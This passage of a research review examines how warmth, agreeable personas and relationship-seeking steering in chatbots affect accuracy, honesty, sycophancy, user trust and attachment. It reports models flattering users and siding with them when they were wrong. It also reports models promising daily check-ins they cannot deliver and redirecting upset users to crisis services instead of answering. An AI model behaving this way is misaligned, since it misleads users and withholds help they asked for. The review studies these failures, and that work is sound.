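The tests also differed in format. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and on TriviaQA they accepted only exact matches. A model that picks an option cannot soften a correction or go along with the user in its own words, so these tests could miss the errors that warmth is most likely to cause.

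Mismatched training data and warmth probably both reduce accuracy. For 8-billion-parameter models, the mismatched data accounts for most of the loss, and warmth adds little. For the larger models, the cold control makes it hard to attribute the loss to the training data alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train the same models on original, cold and warm versions of the same conversations, then test them with free-text questions.

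### Warm prompts

Prompting a model to be warm does not change its weights, so mismatched training data cannot explain any errors the prompt causes. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models their warmth instructions in prompts and found weaker and less consistent effects than with training. In the preprint's figures, the warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy on plain questions from 82.6% to 78.5% but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 78.1% to 82.5%. When users stated a false belief, Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.3 points and Llama's rose by 0.5.

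Shi and colleagues tested eight prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares three of them. The minimal prompt forbids emotional language, the warm prompt is from Ibrahim and colleagues, and the accuracy-first prompt allows warmth where appropriate but forbids agreeing with wrong claims.

| Test | GPT-4o mini: minimal | Warm | Accuracy first | Llama 3.1 8B: minimal | Warm | Accuracy first |
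|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| MedQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| MASK (honesty) | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| CounselBench (1–5) | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.79 | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.78 |

The warm prompt lowered Llama's score by 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA without any training. This counts against the claim that warmth is wrongly blamed for accuracy losses. However, the same prompt greatly improved Llama's maths, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its detailed instructions giving a weak model some structure. The length and layout of a prompt can evidently change accuracy too, so the losses may not come from warmth alone. GPT-4o mini's drop on TriviaQA may also be partly due to scoring,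 because an exact-match test can mark a correct but chatty answer as wrong.

With a shorter prompt that made emotional connection the "highest priority", Llama's empathy score was slightly higher, at 4.69, and its accuracy scores fell less, to 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on MedQA. How much accuracy a model loses for a given amount of empathy therefore depends on the prompt's wording. The accuracy-first prompt raised both models' empathy slightly and their honesty a lot. But when a prompt told GPT-4o mini to save warmth for emotional topics, its CounselBench score fell to 3.35, below its score with the minimal prompt.

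None of the prompts reduced sycophancy much. Shi and colleagues measured it with 900 multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and AI research, each introduced by a user who stated an opinion. With the minimal prompt, Llama picked the user's answer 96% of the time and GPT-4o mini 93%. The best prompt lowered these rates to 77% and 89%. A model that already agrees 96% of the time can hardly agree more often, so this test could not have detected the rise in sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues reported.

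### Training that matches the tests

If mismatched data is the problem, training on examples that resemble the tests should avoid it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 such examples, many from the training portions of the same benchmarks, and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout. The other was direct for maths, logic and legal questions, firm when correcting users, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for emotional support.

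Accuracy held up much better after the uniformly warm training. Llama's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA did not change, and the other two models' scores moved by no more than 3 points. But the gain in empathy mostly disappeared. On CounselBench, Llama rose by only 0.14 and DeepSeek by 0.09, while Qwen3 fell by 0.39. The experiment shows that warm training data need not harm accuracy, but the models may not have become much warmer.

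The results for belief honesty fit the paper's title less well:

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. For Llama, the number of honest answers fell from 63 out of 125 to about 34. Some of the decline may come from the training itself, since this experiment had no version with an unchanged tone. Llama and DeepSeek also lost some honesty when the tone fitted the task. But in all three models, uniformly warm answers were less honest than task-fitted answers to the same questions, by 7 to 29 points.

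Tone is the obvious explanation for that gap, although firm answers to mistaken users may also have taught the models to correct people. In the earlier experiment, however, all three models were more honest after training on the warm data than after training on the unrewritten answers. Warmth seems able to reduce honesty under some training conditions. That claim is narrower than the one Ibrahim and colleagues make, but it still contradicts the idea that empathy does no harm to honesty.

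Shi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding empathetic replies. Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. Most other scores barely moved. They did only one run and did not train a model with a different reward for comparison, so the result is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

They then added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions to test whether emotion changed Llama's and DeepSeek's answers. Unlike the *Nature* study, they found little sign that warm training made models more sensitive to emotion. On TriviaQA, for example, emotional remarks lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points before warm training and 5 points after it. The drop was larger on medical reasoning, where Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29% even before warm training. This was partly because it sometimes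 directed upset users to crisis services instead of answering, which someone with an ordinary medical question might find caring but useless.

### Agreeable personas and agreement with users

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested agreeableness as a trait in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (April 2026), whereas the work above concerns warmth as a style. They wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated every persona on 40 questionnaire items about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, which produced an agreeableness score from 0 to 1.

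Each model then played each persona and responded to 4,950 opinions, typically followed by "Don't you agree?" A program searched the replies for key words and scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users significantly more often. The correlation was .87 for Llama 3.1 8B and .85 for OLMo 3 7B, but only .22 for MiniCPM4 8B. It was −.48 for GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. The smallest model agreed with everything, whatever its persona.

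The abstract gives the largest difference between high- and low-agreeableness personas as 2.33 standard deviations (d = 2.33). That number does not appear in the results table, where the largest value is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The introduction attributes 2.33 to SmolLM3 3B, but the table lists that model at 0.46. The table's smaller figures are still substantial, and the main finding does not depend on the incorrect 2.33.

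More importantly, most of the models agreed with users less when playing a persona than without one. These were the same nine models in which agreeableness correlated with sycophancy. Llama 3.1 8B had an average sycophancy score of 0.36 without a persona and 0.05 with one. A straight line fitted to its results predicts a score of about 0.24 for a maximally agreeable persona, still below the score without a persona. For this model, an agreeable persona seems more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

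Lower scores are not necessarily better. The prompts are about opinions, so a persona that objects to everything scores a perfect 0 without being any more truthful. The scoring program may also have missed agreement that a character expressed in an unusual way.

Shah and colleagues combine agreeableness and sycophancy in a measure they call the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

TTG = (S_p − S_base) × (1 + A_p)

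S_p is the model's sycophancy with the persona, S_base is its sycophancy without one, and A_p is the persona's agreeableness. Values above 0.1 put a persona in the "deceptive zone", and values below −0.1 put it in the "truthful zone". With Llama's average agreeableness of 0.46, the formula gives:

TTG = (0.05 − 0.36) × (1 + 0.46) = −0.31 × 1.46 ≈ −0.45

The paper reports −0.434 because it averages the gap over individual personas instead of using the average scores. By this measure, 99.3% of Llama's personas are in the truthful zone.

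The multiplier is there to give agreeable personas a larger penalty for sycophancy, and it works when a persona makes the model more sycophantic. When the persona makes the model less sycophantic, the multiplier has the opposite effect. Take two invented personas for Llama:

- A grumpy critic with agreeableness 0.1 and sycophancy 0.05 has a gap of −0.31 × 1.1 = −0.34.
- A gentle mediator with agreeableness 0.9 and sycophancy 0.10 has a gap of −0.26 × 1.9 = −0.49.

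The mediator agrees with users twice as much as the critic but gets a more "truthful" score. Most of the models became less sycophantic with a persona, so the formula is misleading for most of the data. The simple difference, S_p − S_base, would be easier to interpret.

These correlations seem to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that an agreeable persona had almost no effect on sycophancy. But Han and colleagues compared that persona with no persona, while the correlations in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* depend on a range of personas that includes very disagreeable ones. Much of the effect could come from critical characters who disagree with everyone. The longer persona descriptions also cover how the character communicates, which may amount to telling the model whether to agree.

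The tasks also differed. Han and colleagues counted how often a model abandoned its own answer to a moral dilemma, whereas Shah and colleagues asked the model to agree with an opinion it had not yet judged. Some evidence suggests that models represent different kinds of agreement separately. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents agreement about facts and about opinions in fairly distinct ways, while Gemma 3 12B represents them more similarly. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to flatter and agreeing to avoid conflict, and finds that these also have distinct internal representations. A trait could therefore increase one kind of agreement without changing another.

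### Correcting users without becoming cold

Newer models still have trouble combining warmth with accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations designed to reveal sycophancy and 110 in which the user's feelings deserve validation. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to validate feelings (at most 5.5% of cases for all but one model). A prompt to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made seven of the eight fail to validate feelings significantly more often across all the conversations. In a smaller test with four models, a version of this prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

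This is the reverse of the problem in the *Nature* study, where making models warmer made them less accurate. Still, the person with chest pain could get a reply that is both warm and accurate, such as "You're not silly to ask, and I know you'd rather wait. Please call an ambulance now." *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) calls this receptive independence, which means acknowledging the user's view while still judging independently.

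Some measures of sycophancy count acknowledgement, common ground and hedging as signs of it, so they would give that reply a worse score. A warm model could then look more sycophantic than a blunt one that gives the same advice. Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by counting wrong answers. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but did not test this.

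### When the model speaks

Voice could add warmth that a transcript does not show. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-realtime, an OpenAI speech model, with 500 MedQA questions in spoken and written form. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower in speech than in writing, and 5.1 points lower when the question came with a remark such as "I'm really scared about this". The remark itself had no detectable effect on accuracy. This is consistent with the *Nature* study, in which users' sadness also had little effect on the original models, because Kim and colleagues did not train gpt-realtime to be warmer.

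Kim and colleagues also wrote 38 conversations in which a user gradually reveals a mental health problem. In the seventh and last message, the user asks the model either to be a regular presence, for example by checking in every day, or to take on a role such as therapist. The model accepted in 58% of spoken conversations and 63% of written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting is a question of honesty as well as safety. A promise to check in every day is false unless the product can contact users on its own, and someone who relies on that promise may not ask a friend or a doctor for help.

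The voice did not become warmer as the model accepted. The last reply was shorter, faster, lower in pitch and quieter than the first three. Two listeners who rated 30 clips agreed poorly on how warm the clips were, though they noticed more warmth in particular phrases and in conversations about bereavement. Kim and colleagues did not compare warmer and cooler versions of the model, so their results cannot show whether warmth led it to accept.

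## How people respond to agreeable chatbots in short experiments

Only experiments with people can test whether users notice an agreeable personality and read it as empathy. Most of these experiments take less than an hour. Researchers typically assign each person one version of a chatbot at random, let them talk to it or read its replies, and then ask them to rate it. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in average ratings is good evidence that the difference between versions caused it.

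In a single session, researchers can measure people's momentary mood, how much they like and trust a chatbot, how empathetic it seems to them, and what they intend to do next. None of these is a measure of lasting wellbeing, and people who say they would use a chatbot again may never do so.

### A kinder voice assistant

In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) varied only agreeableness. Seventy Americans aged 60 to 83 clicked through illustrated scenes set in a home. In each scene, a fictional voice assistant called Robin gave a reminder or alert, then explained why. GPT-5 wrote the explanations. Half the participants heard a highly agreeable Robin, and half heard one low in agreeableness. The table shows the median ratings.

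| Rating | Low agreeableness | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0–100) | 38.2 | 59.3 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.40 | 4.25 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Reliance (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.85 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–5) | 3.75 | 4.07 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 5.25 | 5.75 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the largest effects were on empathy and likeability. Perceived intelligence did not differ significantly. This is direct evidence that people can perceive an assigned trait and interpret it as empathy.

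The Robin experiment is weaker evidence for adding agreeableness to an ordinary assistant, because no participant heard an ordinary version of Robin. Participants complained that the less agreeable version was abrupt and made "unnecessary digs". Dislike of those digs could explain much of the gap between the two versions, just as most of the gap in ratings of written replies in Lee and colleagues' study came from the low-empathy version.

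Every participant heard both routine reminders and emergency alerts. In emergencies, the agreeable Robin still seemed more empathetic and likeable, and people were still more willing to adopt it, but its advantages in trust, reliance and satisfaction were no longer significant. Mathur and colleagues suggest that clarity may matter more than warmth when the stakes are high. That is plausible, but they analysed the two situations separately. With 35 people per group, an effect can be significant in one situation and not the other even if it is equally strong in both.

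Participants relied more on explanations that cited live sensor data from the home than on ones that cited earlier conversations with Robin. They also found the sensor-based explanations more satisfying and thought the assistant was more intelligent when it gave them. An agreeable tone helped on more measures when the explanations cited conversations.

The participants' own agreeableness affected their ratings only when Robin was low in the trait. In that group, more agreeable people liked Robin less (a correlation of −.50), trusted it less (−.36) and were less willing to adopt it (−.42). The participants averaged 4.25 out of 5 on agreeableness, so the experiment provides little evidence about how disagreeable people would react.

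### When more personality stops helping

Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, tested whether people prefer a chatbot with a stronger personality. They gave 150 American adults up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Its prompt set all the Big Five traits to the same level (low, medium or high), with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Fifty people used each of the three versions.

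Northeastern University's *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* quotes chatbot replies to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. The low version suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art, then asked whether either was of interest. The high version suggested the same two but opened with "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

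| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

Participants also liked the medium version best, with a median likeability of 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the low version and 4.3 for the high one. According to the abstract, the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes on all six measures. The detailed tests show a significant advantage over the low version on all six, but over the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The evidence that a strong personality puts people off is therefore weaker than the evidence that a flat one does.

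None of this can be attributed to agreeableness, because the high version was also more extraverted, open, conscientious and emotionally stable than the others. One participant found it exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader", which sounds more like a complaint about extraversion. The prompt for the low version made it disorganised and anxious as well as disagreeable, and any of these traits could have annoyed someone planning a trip. Agreeableness might have helped the high version while extraversion hurt it.

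Rahman and Desai varied the traits together because these traits tend to rise and fall together in people. This may make the profiles more realistic, but it leaves the effect of each trait unknown. Varying only agreeableness while keeping the other four traits at medium would isolate its effect. The existing prompts allow this, since Rahman and Desai checked all 243 combinations of trait levels with personality questionnaires before choosing three to test on people.

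### Trust follows competence more than warmth

People may trust an agreeable reply because it is friendly or because it seems capable. Kadambi and colleagues separated these possibilities in a live-chat experiment by varying warmth and competence independently. The table shows how much ratings rose on a seven-point scale when each quality went from minimal to maximal, and it includes the half of the experiment that varied empathy.

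| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | +0.49 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Warmth mainly increased anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot, and also made people feel closer to it. Raising warmth from medium to maximal made no significant difference to trust or human-likeness, so a developer would gain little on either by going beyond a moderately warm tone.

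Kadambi and colleagues argue that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, but their statistics do not support this well. Warmth and competence did not interact significantly in ratings of human-likeness, and greater warmth reduced frustration on average.

The topic affected how human the chatbot seemed. In the half of the experiment that varied warmth, people who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated its human-likeness at 4.09, while those who discussed biology or history rated it at 3.32. Trust did not differ by topic. An experiment about planning a trip may therefore underestimate how human a chatbot seems to someone who confides in it.

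Participants, aged 21 on average, rated each version after only two brief interactions. They had little chance to test its reliability, so their trust must have depended largely on how capable it sounded. If warmth also increases factual errors, ratings like these would not show it.

### Rating AI higher but choosing people

People can rate a chatbot's empathy highly without wanting its sympathy. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. In three of the four studies, participants imagined events such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. They then picked from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it.

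In the fourth study, people described six of their own experiences and chose a source for the reply to each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these experiences, one from each source the person had chosen. The last column of the table shows how much higher the AI replies scored on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead in empathy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
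| 1. Imagined events, replies by student assistants | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2. The same events, student participants | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Other imagined events, selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Participants tended to choose empathy from humans, even though they rated the AI replies higher and felt more heard by them. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The AI replies had their smallest lead in the third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose replies had earned high empathy ratings. The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time.

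Participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. This complicates one possible explanation for why people choose humans, which is that a person has to make an effort to care. Participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may have judged effort from the writing alone.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people may accept clumsier empathy from someone who knows them well. The studies could not test this, because all the human replies came from strangers. Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available. The studies did not cover that situation either, because participants chose between a human deck and an AI deck.

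The ratings are limited because people rated only replies from sources they had picked. In the fourth study, the human and AI replies also answered different experiences, so some of the gap could reflect which troubles people took to each source. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) avoided this problem by having 556 people compare human and AI replies to the same experiences. These raters also found the AI more compassionate, even when they knew which replies it had written, but they were judging support meant for someone else.

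None of these studies varied the AI's personality, but they show that people can rate one source as more empathetic and still prefer support from another. A developer who makes a chatbot more agreeable could raise its empathy score without making upset people any more likely to turn to it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A reply can also please users while making their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied models that endorse users' actions. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one such post, by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit's top answer was that visitors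 should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The table shows how the sycophantic condition differed from the other on seven-point scales.

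| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

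People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic models. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the models' ability and integrity 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Some described these models as objective or fair.

The first experiment best separates the effects of warmth and sycophancy. Half the replies had a warm, human-like style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of sycophancy on either. This suggests that even a cold model would make users more self-righteous if it always took their side, and that a friendly one would not if it told them they were wrong. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not protect them from the effects of sycophancy either, although they trusted it less than one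 supposedly written by a person.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical model making people more apologetic. The forum's verdict gives a reason to consider this increase an improvement in the imagined conflicts, but nobody established who was at fault in the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also did not check whether anyone in the live chats later reconciled.

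Cheng and colleagues did not assign a personality either. Their results apply to an agreeable chatbot only to the extent that its agreeableness makes it side with users, which varies by model and prompt.

### Matching the chatbot to the user

If people like others who resemble them, a developer might do better by matching each chatbot to its user. Rahman and Desai measured their participants' traits on a scale from 1 to 5 and coded the chatbot's levels as 1, 3 or 5. They then calculated how well each pair matched:

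match = 1 − d / √80

Here d is the distance between the two profiles, found by squaring the difference on each trait, adding the five squares and taking the square root. The largest possible distance is √80, so the score runs from 0 for opposite profiles to 1 for identical ones. Better-matched participants gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations of .23 to .30.

These correlations are hard to interpret because the match score depends heavily on which chatbot a person got. The average participant scored 4.08 on openness, 3.73 on conscientiousness, 2.63 on extraversion, 4.02 on agreeableness and 3.48 on emotional stability. For someone with this profile, the formula gives a match of .34 with the low version, .62 with the high version and .80 with the medium one. Average trust and enjoyment were also lowest for the low version and highest for the medium one. Match scores would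 therefore correlate with these ratings even if nobody cared about similarity.

Rahman and Desai checked for this by controlling for the chatbot version. The match then explained only 0.9% to 2.5% more of the variation in the five ratings for which they give figures. Only the result for trust was statistically significant, and only barely (p = .049). Northeastern University's headline about people preferring chatbots like themselves is much stronger than this evidence supports.

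Earlier findings conflict on whether people prefer chatbots with personalities like their own. Rahman and Desai cite experiments in which people preferred a similar agent, one in which they preferred a complementary agent, and one in which matching a health assistant's personality to its users' brought no significant benefit. When researchers matched several traits separately, extraversion mattered most. In a study of agreeableness, agreeable users particularly appreciated agreeable chatbots, but most users disliked disagreeable ones regardless of their own personality.

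The older adults' ratings fit that last result. Agreeable participants objected more to the less agreeable Robin, but less agreeable participants showed no sign of objecting to the agreeable one. The experiment therefore doesn't support giving disagreeable users a disagreeable assistant.

Matching personalities might still affect mood. In *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience* (2025), Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues had 66 people do three wellbeing exercises with a small humanoid robot. Its personality was standard (what people expect of such a robot), highly extraverted or highly neurotic. The extraverted robot and the neurotic one, which spoke hesitantly, both improved people's emotional state. There was some evidence that the benefit depended on the participant's own traits. The standard robot was moderately agreeable, and the researchers did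 not test other levels of agreeableness.

To test matching properly, researchers would need to measure people's traits first and then randomly assign each person a similar or dissimilar chatbot. They would also need to vary one trait at a time, or a "matched" chatbot could do better just because its personality suits nearly everyone.

### Whether liking is a fair proxy for benefit

Measuring how much people like a chatbot has some value, because a chatbot cannot help people who refuse to use it. An older person who resents an assistant's tone may ignore a useful reminder. When two versions give equally good advice, the one people like better is probably the better choice.

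Ratings of how much people like a chatbot do not show how good its advice is. In the trip-planning experiment, 41 of the 50 people using the medium version, which was the best liked, finished every planning step, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that the best-liked version was the most useful. The agreeable Robin made people more willing to rely on it, though it did not seem any more intelligent to them. Relying on it more would be good if people had previously trusted a sound assistant too little, but bad if the assistant were often wrong.

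Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies raised people's trust and lowered their willingness to repair a relationship. This is the clearest evidence that trust in a chatbot is a poor proxy for its effect on users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a comparison with a neutral chatbot. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

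Other participants who used the sycophantic AI reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), possibly because discussing a conflict with the sycophantic AI left them with a worse opinion of the people involved.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked experienced advisers, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, rather than users, to compare advice on self-discipline from Reddit and from language models. The raters ranked the advice for overall effectiveness and for likely long-term benefit. They preferred the models' advice on both, by a wider margin for long-term benefit. When the researchers had a model revise the advice, revised human comments ranked best for overall effectiveness, but revised GPT-4o comments ranked best for long-term benefit.

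Users may prefer other chatbots to coach-like ones. In a survey of 148 students by the same researchers, many preferred to take a personal problem to a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one. Their choice varied with their current wellbeing and their trust in AI.

Expert rankings are still predictions, since nobody followed the advice and reported the results. A short experiment could come closer to measuring benefit by using an outcome that can be checked independently, such as whether users notice an error planted in the advice. It would still miss slower changes, including a decline in the chatbot's appeal over several weeks.

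## What month-long trials show about attachment, mood and mental health

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks to see whether a chatbot's appeal lasts and whether its users end up better off. They talked to a randomly assigned version of a model every weekday. The versions differed in how much relationship-seeking behavior the model showed.

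### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, define relationship-seeking by a model's human-like cues and relationship-building behaviour. Human-like cues include humour, simulated emotion and claims of experiences a model cannot have had. In relationship-building, the model might share more about itself over time or show a personal interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding reply is formal and impersonal.

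Suppose a user writes, "I've got the house to myself this weekend." A strongly relationship-seeking model might answer, "Lucky you! I always end up baking on weekends like that. Tell me all about it on Monday." A relationship-avoiding one might answer, "Do you need help planning activities?"

To move a model between these styles, the researchers added a steering vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. They learned the vector from about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Let S be the change in the log-probability of the relationship-seeking reply when training adds the vector, and A the change for the relationship-avoiding reply. Training minimises

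loss = −log σ(0.1 × (S − A))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the vector has no effect, S and A are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If it doubles the probability of the relationship-seeking reply and halves that of the other, S − A is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. In a random half of cases, training subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite change, so the same vector can push the model in either direction.

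The trial used relationship-seeking strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how sociable, warm and human-like the model seemed rose steadily with strength, while ratings of its coherence showed no significant trend. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots that year were already somewhat relationship-seeking.

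Participants could have undone the treatment by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given their style in a prompt. This vector was therefore harder to override than the steering in Frising and Balcells's work, which a written character description cancelled. These tests used strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, so the weaker settings in the trial may have been easier to override. The unsteered model was about as easy to override as the prompted ones, so the main analysis leaves out strength 0 and compares positive strengths with negative ones.

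### How the trial worked

The researchers randomized each participant on three factors. The first was vector strength, which had five settings with about 400 people each.

The second was the topic. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships. The others debated UK policy with a model that argued for one side. In both groups, people chose their subjects from a list of 25.

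The third was memory. For half the participants, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For the rest, the model had no information from earlier conversations.

Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. They completed the scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before the first week and after the last. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

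A separate group of 1,506 people, recruited from the same pool, had one session with one of the models and answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. The researchers used this group to see which effects require repeated contact.

The table shows the main results for the month. Each figure is the average for relationship-seeking models (strengths 0.5 and 1) minus the average for relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), on scales from 0 to 100.

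| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Relying on it | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
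| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

### Appeal that fades

People rated the model most engaging and likeable at a moderate relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, and gave it lower ratings at 1. Rahman and Desai's trip-planning experiment varied different traits, but its participants also liked the chatbot with a medium-strength personality best.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the more formal, relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so each change accounted for about half of the narrowing. A developer who compared the two styles after a single chat would overestimate the later gap almost threefold.

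Participants judged the styles almost equally helpful throughout the month. They evidently separated a model's pleasantness from its usefulness, and the styles differed only in how pleasant they seemed.

In the first session, participants rated the model 2.6 points more engaging on emotional topics than on political ones, but the difference over the whole month was not significant. They also rated the emotional conversations 4.34 points less helpful. Giving the model a memory did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

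### Attachment that grows

Researchers who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave each cigarette and hardly enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots. They measured liking with the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting, which they call separation distress, was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

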